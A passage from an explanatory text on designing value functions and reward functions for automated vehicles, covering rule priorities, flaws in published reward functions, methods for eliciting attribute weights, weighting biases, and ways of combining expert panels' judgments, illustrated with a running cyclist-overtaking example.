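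Censi and colleagues tested how the order of the rules affects overtaking, using a stationary vehicle instead of a cyclist. The top rule was to avoid getting stuck behind the vehicle, and the bottom rule was to take a short path. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When the two were swapped, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

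These are the wide and narrow passes from the cyclist example. Waiting was not an option because a parked vehicle blocks the lane. A slow cyclist only delays the car, so someone would have to decide how slow a cyclist must be before the top rule applies.

In a second experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres a second, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the vehicle there more slowly. When the rulebook ranked avoiding fault strictly above avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, even though the impact was harder.

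Censi and colleagues want public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, to decide such priorities. They consider the order open to discussion, except that human safety comes first. NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. With roughly 17 rules per group, many conflicts would arise within groups, and designers would still need weights or further priorities to resolve them.

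### A general model for automated driving

In *Matemáticas y vehículos autónomos*, Ríos Insua and Naveiro (2023) explain how they and Caballero chose the objectives for the utility model in *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems*. They took the objectives from the transport literature, grouped them with a mind map, arranged them in a tree and had an outside panel of experts validate the result. The panel therefore reviewed a finished list, which carries risks.

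| Group | Objectives to improve | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Fuel use, trip duration, passenger discomfort | Money, time, the car's movements |
| Safety | Injuries and deaths inside and outside the car, respect for life, damage to the car, infrastructure and the environment | Numbers of people, probability of death or injury, money, emissions |
| Reputation | The manufacturer's reputation, society's perceptions | Constructed scales, media attention |

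Legality is not on the list, so the model does not directly score a lawful pass higher than an unlawful one. The list may also count some harms twice, since an injury that makes the news would lower the scores for both safety and reputation.

The model in *Towards Acceptance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Jamson, Risvas and colleagues, uses the multiplicative form, on the assumption that most people's preferences will naturally satisfy the necessary independence conditions. The answers about gap and speed suggest that this assumption could fail.

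Jamson and colleagues also simulate how a regulator might use the model with three objectives: trip duration, safety inside the car and safety outside it. The regulator requires that, over a set distance, the average plus two standard deviations not exceed 1.4 for injuries and 0.25 for deaths. With a weight of 0.1 on inside safety, any weight of 0.2 or more on trip duration breaks these limits, so the regulator chooses 0.1 for duration, 0.1 for inside safety and 0.8 for outside safety. A manufacturer then raises the weight on inside safety to 0.7 to attract buyers, which reduces the weight on outside safety to 0.2. The simulated car now breaks the limits, and Jamson and colleagues argue that the manufacturer could reasonably be liable for an accident.

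*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021), by the same team, contrasts egalitarian utility functions, which maximise social welfare, with self-preserving ones, which maximise the driver's chance of survival. Ríos Insua and Naveiro consider a function egalitarian if it gives the same weight to the safety of the car's passengers and of people in other vehicles. But equal weights are egalitarian only if the ranges of the two attributes cover the same amount of harm. If the worst outcome is one death inside the car and eight outside, an additive function with weights of 0.1 and 0.8 values each life equally.

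The German ethics code of 2017 ranks some of these objectives. *What should AI see?* (2022) reports that Rule 7 requires vehicles, as far as is technically feasible, to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. A weighted function complies only if the greatest such damage in its range counts less than the slightest injury, so putting people above property in a rulebook is simpler. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another. On a strict reading, no weights would satisfy it, because any function that adds up deaths lets one person's safety compensate for another's death.

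### Faults in published reward functions

A finished function needs testing before it goes into a vehicle. Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for reward functions. One of the simplest compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine published functions for which the researchers could calculate the totals scored the crash higher.

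Their next check asks how much risk a function accepts. It looks for the probability of success, *p*, at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

U(parked) = *p* × U(success) + (1 − *p*) × U(crash)

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, a crash −900 and staying parked 0. Then *p* is 0.9, which means nine successful trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, a car that crashes once every 95 kilometres scores as well as one that stays parked. The crash penalty would have to be about 100,000 times the value of a completed trip to raise that distance to a million kilometres.

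Even the most cautious of the nine functions would rate a car as acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 do. One of the nine came from the racing game, where crashes matter less.

Designers might worry that a car penalized heavily for crashes would never learn to drive, since a beginner is safest staying parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a low penalty and gradually raising it to its proper level. The low penalty is then only a training aid, and the value function still reflects how bad a crash is.

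They also warn of loopholes and missing attributes. For example, a car can collect a poorly designed reward for progress repeatedly by driving in circles. A function that rewards progress but leaves out passengers' experience gives the car no reason to avoid harsh acceleration.

### When the stakes change

In the questionnaire study, the ratings of some attributes differed between critical and ordinary scenarios, so one weight per attribute may not be enough. But one weight can sometimes be enough, because a change in the facts can change the decision even when the weights stay the same. Ríos Insua and Naveiro describe a simulated car deciding whether to change lanes near a human driver. With the same utility function, changing lanes was best in 95% of runs on a dry road, and staying in lane was best in 95% of runs on a wet road.

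Although the car adapted to the road, it was not safe. About 16% of the encounters on the dry road destroyed both vehicles and killed people in both, compared with 1.7% on the wet road. Ríos Insua and Naveiro conclude that most encounters were safe, but few passengers would accept the dry-road risk to change lanes. The first thing to check is how much weight the value function gives to deaths.

A single set of weights is hard to use when one scale has to cover both slight and catastrophic harm. Suppose the scale for physical harm runs from no injury to one death, and a wider pass reduces the chance of killing the cyclist by one in a million. The score for harm then improves by 0.000001. For that improvement to outweigh a small loss of comfort, the weight for harm might have to be hundreds of thousands of times the weight for comfort, and nobody can judge such a ratio reliably.

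One remedy is to use separate functions for ordinary driving and for critical situations. The first covers gaps, delays and comfort over modest ranges. The second covers injuries and deaths, and may leave out comfort. Gros and colleagues likewise intend their ethical goal function to adapt to the situation. For regions with different driving cultures, Knox and colleagues discuss writing either several functions or a single one that takes the context as an input.

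The experiment with drawings and animations showed that people disagree about which scenes are critical, so a vehicle with separate functions needs a measurable threshold for switching between them, such as a predicted chance of serious injury. If the prediction fluctuates around the threshold, the vehicle could keep switching functions and reverse a decision halfway past the cyclist. Designers can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for switching back.

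The two functions also have to share a scale. Otherwise, a planner using the ordinary function could choose a path that saves ten seconds but is likely to end in an emergency, because that function leaves out the harm that might follow. The ordinary function therefore needs a penalty for the chance of entering a critical situation, and somebody has to decide how much delay, in seconds, is worth accepting to avoid that chance.

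## Asking specialists for weights

The value function for the cyclist now has attributes, scales and a formula, but no weights. Organisers can get weights from a panel by asking members to rate each attribute, divide a fixed number of points among the attributes, value improvements in them, or compare them in pairs. The same person often gives different weights under different methods, and the difference can be large enough to change the manoeuvre the vehicle chooses.

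### Why a rating of importance is not a weight

A weight always refers to a range. The question "How important is the cyclist's safety compared with punctuality?" includes no levels, so the answer cannot be a weight. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the example of a job seeker who cares most about a high salary but would still not take an otherwise worse job for ten Finnish marks more.

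*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows that using importance ratings as weights can give too much weight to a criterion on which the options barely differ. In its example, a buyer gives price an importance of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars on the shortlist cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest wins with 7.0 points. The most expensive gets 3.0 (Monat prints 0.3), although it is the best on everything else and costs only $200 more. Adjusting the weight of price for this small range lowers it to 0.18, and the most expensive car then wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

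Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, call direct questions about importance meaningless and say they refuse to answer them. Most people do answer, probably because they supply their own range. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded that people have a plausible range in mind and keep it when the actual options change. On a panel, a crash investigator might imagine a gap shrinking to ten centimetres while a traffic lawyer imagines one metre, so their ratings would look comparable but refer to different ranges.

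### Direct rating and sharing out points

In direct rating, each specialist gives every attribute a score, for instance from 0 to 100, and the organiser divides each score by the total to get the weights. In one version, the simple multi-attribute rating technique (SMART), the specialist gives 10 points to the least important attribute and works upwards. Direct rating takes a few minutes, needs no training and can be done by email, but it allows a specialist to give every attribute the same high score.

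Having the specialist divide 100 points among the attributes prevents this, because every point for one attribute has to come from another. The task is easy with four attributes, but with ten the specialist spends much of the time making the points add up to 100.

People may also start from equal weights and adjust them too little, as Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) propose in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. The evidence for this is mixed. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice* and found no sign that participants favoured equal weights.

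If a specialist does divide the points evenly, the even split still affects how the options rank. In the cyclist example, with 25 points for each attribute, overtaking wide scores 75, overtaking narrowly 70 and staying behind 62.5. Overtaking narrowly ranks above staying behind only because the specialist has not thought hard enough about the weights.

Organisers can improve both methods by printing the worst and best levels beside each attribute and asking about the improvement from worst to best, which is the central question in swing weighting.

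### Swing weighting

For the cyclist, swing weighting takes four steps:

1. The specialist imagines a manoeuvre that is as bad as the model allows on everything. The car leaves 0.5 metres, breaks the law, loses 60 seconds and gives its passengers the least comfortable ride on the scale.
2. The specialist chooses the one attribute they would most like to move to its best level. That improvement gets 100 points.
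3. They rank the other improvements and say how many points each is worth compared with the 100.
4. The organiser divides each number by the total.

No real manoeuvre is that bad, since a car that squeezes past the cyclist would not also lose a minute. The organiser should explain that the starting point is only a device for comparing improvements. Suppose one specialist answers like this:

| Improvement | Points | Weight |
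|---|---|---|
| Gap from 0.5 to 2.0 metres | 100 | 0.59 |
| Unlawful to lawful | 40 | 0.24 |
| Delay from 60 seconds to none | 20 | 0.12 |
| Comfort from worst to best | 10 | 0.06 |

Staying behind gets full marks for the gap and for legality, and half marks for comfort, so its total is (100 + 40 + 5) / 170, or 0.85. Overtaking wide scores 0.76 and overtaking narrowly scores 0.40, so the vehicle stays behind.

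The result depends on the 40 points for legality. Staying behind scores 105 points without them and overtaking wide scores 130, so overtaking wide would rank higher if legality were worth less than 25 points.

Few specialists could say whether they meant 40 points or 24. But if a minute of delay is worth 20 points and every second counts equally, 40 points equal two minutes of delay and 25 points equal 75 seconds. The organiser can therefore ask whether the car should lose two minutes to avoid crossing a line on an empty road. If the specialist would accept only one minute, legality should have 20 points, and the car should overtake. The break-even point also depends on the situation, and drops to about 11 points in the simulated encounter with a delay of 17 seconds.

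### When the range changes

Suppose another specialist gives legality 20 points and otherwise agrees with the first. Overtaking wide now wins by 130 to 125. The organisers then decide that the function must also cover longer roads, so they double the range of delay to 120 seconds. The cyclist encounter is the same, but its 60-second delay is now halfway along the scale, so staying behind scores 0.5 for delay instead of 0.

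A consistent specialist doubles the points for delay to 40, because the improvement is now twice as large. Overtaking wide still wins, by 150 to 145. If a specialist leaves delay at 20 points, staying behind wins by 135 to 130. That specialist has unintentionally halved the value of each second of delay, and the car behaves differently because the scale changed. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* gives the general warning that the ranking depends on the choice of scales if the weights stay fixed.

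In experiments, people do neglect the range. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and compared weights obtained from direct judgments of ratios with weights estimated statistically by regression. Participants adjusted their weights too little under both methods, and the shortfall was greater for direct judgments.

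Von Nitzsch and Weber also devised an index of the adjustment, which is 1 if people adjust fully and 0 if they do not adjust at all. If the points for the other attributes stay the same, it is

(points given − old points) / (consistent points − old points)

Monat lists their results as running from 0.17 to 0.75, with an average of 0.34, though elsewhere in the same article the typical adjustment is about half of what it should be. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments on three methods: direct importance ratings, swing weighting, and trade-off weighting, in which people adjust one option until it is exactly as good as another. Applying the index values that Monat gives for Fischer's results to the cyclist example produces these totals:

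| Method | Index | Points for delay (should be 40) | Overtake wide | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | 0.12 | 22.4 | 132.4 | 136.2 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 32.4 | 142.4 | 141.2 |
| Trade-off weighting | 0.63 to 0.78 | 32.6 to 35.6 | 142.6 to 145.6 | 141.3 to 142.8 |

In this example, the manoeuvre stays the same only if the specialist makes more than half of the required adjustment. Swing weighting narrowly meets this condition, but direct rating does not. Swing weighting is not always enough, though. In Monat's car example, an index of 0.62 still leaves the cheapest car ahead, by 5.07 to 4.94.

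Monat therefore proposes dropping swing weighting. The analyst would fix each scale at the extremes that people already have in mind, such as $4,000 and $6,000 for a large television, and then ask about importance. Over 61% of the participants in Monat's experiments preferred rating importance to swing weighting, and some found swing weighting confusing. But Monat acknowledges that nobody has yet confirmed that people have such scales in mind. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested weights based on an intuitive range and found them no better than the other weights.

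A vehicle needs fixed scales because one value function has to serve many encounters, and organisers can use these scales while still asking specialists about swings. Monat also objects that swing weights on a fixed scale would count the range twice, but they would not, because a weight has to refer to whatever range its scale covers.

It is unclear whether specialists would neglect ranges less than the students who took part in most of these experiments. Monat reports that Beattie and Baron found people adjusting their weights to the range in only one of six experiments, the one with scales unlike any they knew. This suggests that familiarity makes people keep their usual weights. However, Yeung and Soman found more adjustment when attributes were easier to evaluate.

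An organiser can test a panel by asking each member to weight delay twice, some time apart, first with a range of 60 seconds and then with a range of 120. The points given to delay should roughly double. If they do not, the organiser can convert both answers into points per minute and ask the member which one they meant.

### Pairwise comparison

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed, specialists compare attributes two at a time. They say which of the two matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Four attributes need six comparisons, which the analyst enters in a grid. Each number below shows how many times as important the row is as the column:

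| | Gap | Legality | Delay | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Legality | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Delay | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Comfort | 1/9 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

A quick way to get the weights is to multiply the four numbers in each row, take the fourth root, and divide each root by the sum of all four. This gives 0.60, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.06, close to the first specialist's swing weights. Saaty's calculation uses the grid's principal eigenvector and gives nearly the same answer.

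Six comparisons are more than the minimum of three, so the analyst can check whether they contradict each other. The consistency ratio is

CR = [(λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1)] / RI

Here *n* is the number of attributes and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the grid, which equals *n* if the answers are perfectly consistent and rises as they conflict. RI is the average value of the term in square brackets for randomly filled grids, which is about 0.90 for four attributes. By convention, a ratio of up to 0.10 is acceptable.

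The grid above has a ratio below 0.01. Suppose the specialist had instead called delay three times as important as legality. This conflicts with the other answers, which rate the gap three times as important as legality and five times as important as delay, and so imply that legality matters more than delay. The ratio rises to 0.14, and overtaking wide now scores higher than staying behind, at 0.85 to 0.77. Using this check, the analyst would know to go back to the specialist about an answer that changed the manoeuvre.

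A good consistency ratio shows only that a specialist's answers agree with each other. A specialist can ignore the ranges in all six comparisons and still answer consistently, and the usual questions do not mention ranges. Pöyhönen tested the method with and without ranges in the questions and found no clear difference, but attributed this partly to the design of the experiment.

The 1-to-9 scale also limits the weights a panel can give. Marttunen and colleagues cite a calculation that no attribute can get a weight above 0.75 if there are four attributes, or above 0.50 if there are ten. In either case, a panel could not give physical harm nine tenths of the total. Equal steps on the scale also change the weights unequally. With two attributes, moving from 1 to 2 raises the preferred one's weight from 0.50 to 0.67, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it only from 0.89 to 0.90.

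Many specialists would rather answer in words, but the words do not have stable meanings. Pöyhönen compared the standard scale, on which "strongly more important" stands for a ratio of 5, with a more even one on which it stands for 2.33. For two attributes, the phrase gives the preferred one a weight of 0.83 on the first scale and 0.70 on the second. People chose the phrase about equally often on both scales, in 22% and 18% of their answers.

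### The best-worst method

Pairwise comparison becomes slow as the list grows, because *n* attributes need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. Jafar Rezaei's best-worst method, introduced in 2015, cuts the number to 2*n* − 3. The specialist picks the most and the least important attributes, compares the most important with each of the others, and then compares each of the others with the least important. A computer then finds the weights that minimize the largest mismatch with these answers.

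For the cyclist, the gap is the most important attribute and comfort the least. With the same answers as in the first grid, a linear version of the method gives weights of 0.60, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.06, and the vehicle again stays behind. The specialist makes five comparisons instead of six, but the one left out, legality against delay, largely determines whether the vehicle waits or overtakes wide. An organiser who uses this method should add that question.

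The case for the best-worst method rests on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes earlier work by Rezaei in which people gave weights by SMART and by swing weighting in a task with known correct answers. Under both methods, they gave too much weight to minor attributes and too little to major ones. The best-worst method, which has a starting point at each end, produced a wider spread of weights.

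Sun and colleagues then had 336 people use trade-off weighting to weigh three attributes of a flat. The weights differed significantly depending on whether the questions used the most or the least important attribute as the reference, and using both reduced this bias. Rezaei invented the method and took part in these studies, so a test by another group would strengthen the evidence.

### Which method suits a busy panel

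The number of judgments matters when a panel of five to twenty specialists has little time:

| Method | Numbers to give for 4 attributes | For 10 attributes | Does the question state the ranges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 4 | 10 | Not usually |
| Sharing out 100 points | 4 | 10 | Not usually |
| Swing weighting | 3, after ranking | 9, after ranking | Yes |
| Pairwise comparison | 6 | 45 | Not usually |
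| Best-worst method | 5 | 17 | Not usually |

Direct rating is good enough for deciding which attributes to drop. Sharing out points suits a short meeting about a few attributes, because members can see at once how the others divided theirs. Pairwise comparison is worth the extra time if there are no more than five or six attributes and the organiser wants to catch mistakes. The best-worst method is better for a longer list in a questionnaire.

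Swing weighting in separate interviews is the strongest option for the final weights. It requires few answers, and the interviewer tells specialists the ranges and converts their points into seconds of delay while they are there to correct the conversion. An organiser who has to use a questionnaire can add the ranges to any of the other methods.

Pöyhönen concluded that all the weighting methods are equally acceptable in practice, and that what matters is that the analyst checks the answers with the person who gave them. Morton and Fasolo consider no method perfect but prefer swing and trade-off weighting to direct ratings, because these methods respond better to each attribute's range. Their argument is stronger for a vehicle, since the ranges will change whenever developers extend the value function to new roads.

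The checking is necessary because, as Pöyhönen found, people tend to move in even steps from whatever number the method starts with. Someone who starts from 10 for the least important attribute might give four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 points. The same person, starting from 100 for the most important, might give them 70, 80, 90 and 100. The order is the same, but the top attribute's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.29.

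If the order is gap, legality, delay, comfort, the first set of numbers makes the car stay behind, by 115 points to 100, and the second makes it overtake wide, by 250 to 225. The answers mostly record a ranking, and the method's starting number sets the relative sizes of the weights. The interviewer can check whether the person means more than a ranking by asking whether the improvement in comfort is really worth 70% of the improvement in the gap.

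In 1991, von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding had 200 people weigh the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites by four methods, including swing and trade-off weighting. Pöyhönen cites their study as one of several in which the methods produced different weights. Marttunen and colleagues point out that researchers cannot say in any of this work which weights are a person's true ones. If two methods give different results for the manoeuvre, the organiser has to take both back to the specialist.

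### Splitting an attribute in two

Weights also depend on how finely the organisers divide the list of attributes. For example, they could split delay into the passengers' delay and the delay of drivers stuck behind. The first specialist meant the 20 points for delay to cover both, but might give 20 points to each if asked about them separately. Delay would then have 40 points in all, and overtaking wide would beat staying behind by 150 to 145.

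Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested for this effect. Participants weighted the same three objectives, described by three attributes in some versions and by up to six in others. They gave more weight to the objectives described in more detail.

In an example from Pöyhönen's later data, a group weighted two objectives directly and gave them average weights of 0.47 and 0.53. When the group instead weighted two parts of the first objective and four parts of the second, the parts added up to 0.36 and 0.64. Dividing the second objective more finely had raised its share by 11 percentage points.

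But one member of that group was almost perfectly consistent, giving the two objectives 0.23 and 0.77 when weighting them directly and 0.21 and 0.79 when weighting their parts. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998), Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen argue that averages over a large group cannot show what individuals do. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), they and Hans Vrolijk report that splitting an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it, so an organiser cannot correct for splitting by subtracting a fixed amount from the weight of every divided attribute.

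Ranking is the quickest task, but it is especially vulnerable to how attributes are split. One common formula turns a ranking of two attributes into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and a ranking of three into 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. If the gap ranks above delay, delay has a weight of 0.25. Splitting delay into two attributes that both rank below the gap raises its total weight to 0.39, even though the specialist's opinion is the same.

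Instructions do not reliably prevent the bias. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, studied local residents and students who weighed the effects of regulating a lake and river system. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias appeared even though participants had been told to avoid it. Some students treated the exercise as a calculation to get right, which would hide the bias without improving their judgment.

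Specialists can also weight broad groups of attributes before the attributes within them, and some analysts keep those attributes hidden until the group weights are fixed. Splitting an attribute then cannot directly add to its group's total, but the result depends instead on how the organisers group the attributes. If they put delay and comfort together as the passengers' interests and treat the gap and legality as separate groups, an even split gives each group a third. Delay and comfort then get a sixth each, and staying behind beats overtaking wide by 0.75 to 0.67. Overtaking wide won when the weight was split evenly over the ungrouped attributes.

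The simplest check is to ask for the weights of the whole and its parts on separate occasions. If the parts add up to 40 points and the whole gets 20, the specialist can decide which number to keep.

### Weights for crash decisions

Liu, Luo and Sheng (2024), in *Applying AVWEWM to ethical decision-making during autonomous vehicle crashes*, derived weights from people's choices in dilemmas instead of asking for the weights directly. They wrote 116 dilemmas in which a car must either go straight and hit one party or swerve and hit another. Teachers, students and their families returned 1,006 valid questionnaires, containing 15,090 answers. In one dilemma, a little girl crosses on a red light and an old woman crosses on a green one, and 86% of respondents chose to protect the woman.

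Liu and colleagues used 84 of the dilemmas to calculate weights for five attributes. For each party in a dilemma, they coded an attribute 2 if it favoured protecting that party, 0 if it counted against doing so, and 1 if the two parties were alike. The old woman, for example, has a 2 for traffic law and a 0 for age. They calculated the weights from entropy, which measures how evenly an attribute's codes are spread over the dilemmas. Attributes with a less even spread get larger weights. In a second version, they first multiplied each code by the share of respondents in the majority.

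| Attribute | Plain entropy weight | Weight adjusted for majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Species (human or animal) | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Harm | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Obeying traffic law | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Number of victims | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The procedure is unsuitable for a value function because the spread of the codes depends on which dilemmas the researchers wrote. The top weight, for species, is an example. The worked example codes the party that the majority protected, and the majority never preferred an animal to a human, so species is always coded 1 or 2. The published entropy fits a set in which 43 of the 84 dilemmas pitted a human against an animal. If only 20 had, with the other codes unchanged, the plain weight would have risen from 0.32 to about 0.50 without anyone caring more about humans.

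The codes also ignore the range, so these weights have the same fault as importance ratings. A party with one extra person gets the same 2 as a party with ten extra, and a slight difference in harm is coded the same as a fatal one. The weight for age is open to a different objection, because the German ethics code of 2017 forbids choosing between victims by age. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that using age discriminates against old people, but they kept it because most respondents favoured the young.

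They then tested the weights on 40 dilemmas and report that the plain version matched the majority in 34 and the adjusted version in 35, but their results table shows 33 and 34. Either way, a difference of one dilemma is no evidence that the adjusted version is better. At least eight of the test dilemmas must also have been among the 84 used to set the weights, since there were only 116. Two test dilemmas have identical scores in both versions but opposite majorities, so the five codes probably miss something that mattered to respondents.

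*Application and design of a decision-making model in ethical dilemma* (Liu, Sheng and Tao, 2025) has since proposed another multi-factor model for the same kind of crash. An analyst could make better use of the earlier study's 15,090 answers by estimating the weights that best explain what people chose, instead of measuring how the dilemmas were coded.

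## Combining the answers of specialists who disagree

Each specialist's set of weights gives a separate value function, but the vehicle needs a single one. The organisers can average the functions, which works well if everyone answered the same question and judged it slightly differently. But if one specialist took the smallest gap to mean a collision, that misunderstanding will affect the average. The organisers should therefore find out why the answers differ before combining them.

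### Four reasons for a difference

Suppose two specialists both give the gap 100 points, but one gives legality 40 points and the other gives it 10. The one who gave 40 might be thinking of any of these things:

| Cause | What the specialist has in mind | What the organisers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Cars that cross the line often meet oncoming traffic | Show everyone the same crash data, and count that risk under safety |
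| Meaning | Legality includes the example the car sets for other drivers | Define the attribute and ask again |
| Range | The worst level is dangerous driving, not crossing one line | State the worst and best levels and ask again |
| Values | Breaking the law is wrong even on an empty road | Combine the weights, or report them separately |

The interviewer can find the cause of a disagreement by asking each specialist what would happen if the car crossed the line, what legality covers, and what they pictured as the worst case. If both specialists answer the same way and still want different points, they probably disagree about values.

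### Putting everyone on one scale

Specialists' scores can't be averaged directly if each specialist chooses their own top score. Suppose a traffic lawyer scores out of 100 and gives the gap 100, legality 40, delay 20 and comfort 10. Two driving instructors score out of ten, and each gives the gap 10, legality 1, delay 4 and comfort 1. The averages are 14 for legality, 9.3 for delay and 4 for comfort. The vehicle stays behind if legality has more weight than delay plus half of comfort, so with these averages it waits.

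In the first calculation, the lawyer's view prevailed over those of two colleagues because the lawyer used bigger numbers. If the organisers instead divide each person's points by that person's total before averaging, the weights are 0.12 for legality, 0.21 for delay and 0.06 for comfort, and the vehicle overtakes wide.

Rescaling does not help if the specialists had different ranges in mind, so the organisers have to settle the ranges first.

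### What an average does to a minority

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used averaging on a large scale, with data from the Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million people had each compared about 14 pairs of crash outcomes. The researchers estimated a set of weights for each person and took the mean.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what this mean does to a minority. Their model has two camps, and everyone within a camp has the same weights. They asked how often the averaged function sides with the minority when the camps disagree. If the minority's share is α and the angle between the camps' weights, drawn as arrows of equal length, is θ, the minority wins a share φ/θ of the disputes, where

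tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

A minority of 30% therefore wins 28% of disputes when the angle is 60 degrees, 26% at 90 degrees and 13% at 150 degrees. On a vehicle panel the loss is usually small, because nobody gives a negative weight to safety or punctuality, and arrows with no negative components are at most 90 degrees apart. But the model also assumes that all kinds of dispute are equally common. If the same dispute keeps coming up, as with the cyclist, the averaged function settles it the same way each time, so one camp always loses.

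Averaging also rewards exaggeration. In the earlier panel of three engineers and nine ethicists, legality had an average weight of 0.15 and delay had 0.18, so the car overtook. If the engineers had claimed a weight of 0.45 for legality instead of their true 0.30, the average would have been 0.19 and the car would have waited. The ethicists could respond by claiming a weight of zero. Feffer and colleagues show that when both groups exaggerate, either they never stop adjusting their claims or the majority wins every dispute.

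A few exaggerated answers have little effect on the median, which on that panel is 0.10 whatever the three engineers claim. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) suggests using the median, or a mean that leaves out the extremes, when a few very high or low answers would distort the result. But the median can fail to reflect the views of a large minority. It would still be 0.10 with five engineers on the panel of 12, and it would jump to 0.30 with seven. Medians for separate attributes also don't have to add up to 1, so the organisers may need to rescale them.

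A third rule is to draw one panel member at random for each decision and use that member's weights. Each camp's weights are then used in proportion to its size, and nobody gains by exaggerating. However, two identical cars could treat the same cyclist differently, which would be hard to explain to the cyclist.

### Giving better experts more influence

These rules treat all members as equally reliable. Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, instead gives more influence to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used it to combine forecasts, with seed questions about past changes in food prices. For a vehicle panel, one seed question could be what average gap drivers left on a road where researchers had measured it.

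For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one, so over 20 questions, about two of the true answers should fall outside the expert's intervals. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If four of the 20 answers fall outside, evenly split between the two sides, the score is about 0.62, and it drops to about 0.0001 if ten do.

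A second score, for information, rewards narrow intervals, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving very wide ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that experts whose calibration falls below a chosen minimum get no weight at all. For the rest,

expert's weight ∝ calibration × information

In the example, the difference in calibration is so large that the second expert would have almost no influence.

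Cooke and Goossens compared Cooke's Classical Model with equal weighting in 45 cases, and the model scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the test favoured the model, because the test used the same scoring formula and seed questions that had set the experts' weights. Seed questions can also overlap, so that one gap in an expert's knowledge produces several wrong answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

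Cooke's method suits probabilities and quantities, such as the risk that a narrow pass injures the cyclist. It can't score experts on value weights, such as how much legality matters, because nobody has correct answers to check them against. Organisers could ask experts to predict the public's weights and check the predictions against a survey, but that would test only their knowledge of public opinion. Organisers also shouldn't use experts' scores on factual questions to weight their opinions about values, because an engineer who predicts braking distances well would then get extra influence over how much the law should count.

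### Questionnaires in rounds, and meetings

Organisers can also give members a chance to revise their answers before combining them. The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation, does this without a meeting. Rowe and Wright list four necessary features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback, and a statistical summary of the final answers. For the cyclist, it could run like this:

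1. Members list attributes separately, and the organisers merge the lists.
2. The organisers state the ranges and ask each member for weights.
3. They send everyone the group's median for each attribute and the range that covers the middle half of the answers. Members outside that range explain their answers anonymously.
4. Members give their weights again. The organisers stop when the answers settle, usually after about three rounds of weights, and take the mean or median.

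Rowe and Wright stress that settled answers may still differ. If members have good reasons for their differences, adding rounds to force a consensus would be a mistake.

One review found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in one. Compared with the unweighted average of answers from people who never interacted, Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. These studies used questions with correct answers, so they are not direct evidence about setting the weights in a value function.

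A facilitated workshop is faster when members disagree about what an attribute means, because they can ask and get an answer at once. However, confident speakers may sway the rest. In the nominal group technique, members answer privately, discuss the results, and answer privately again. Rowe and Wright found no convincing evidence that this is more accurate than Delphi.

### Nineteen experts and four policies

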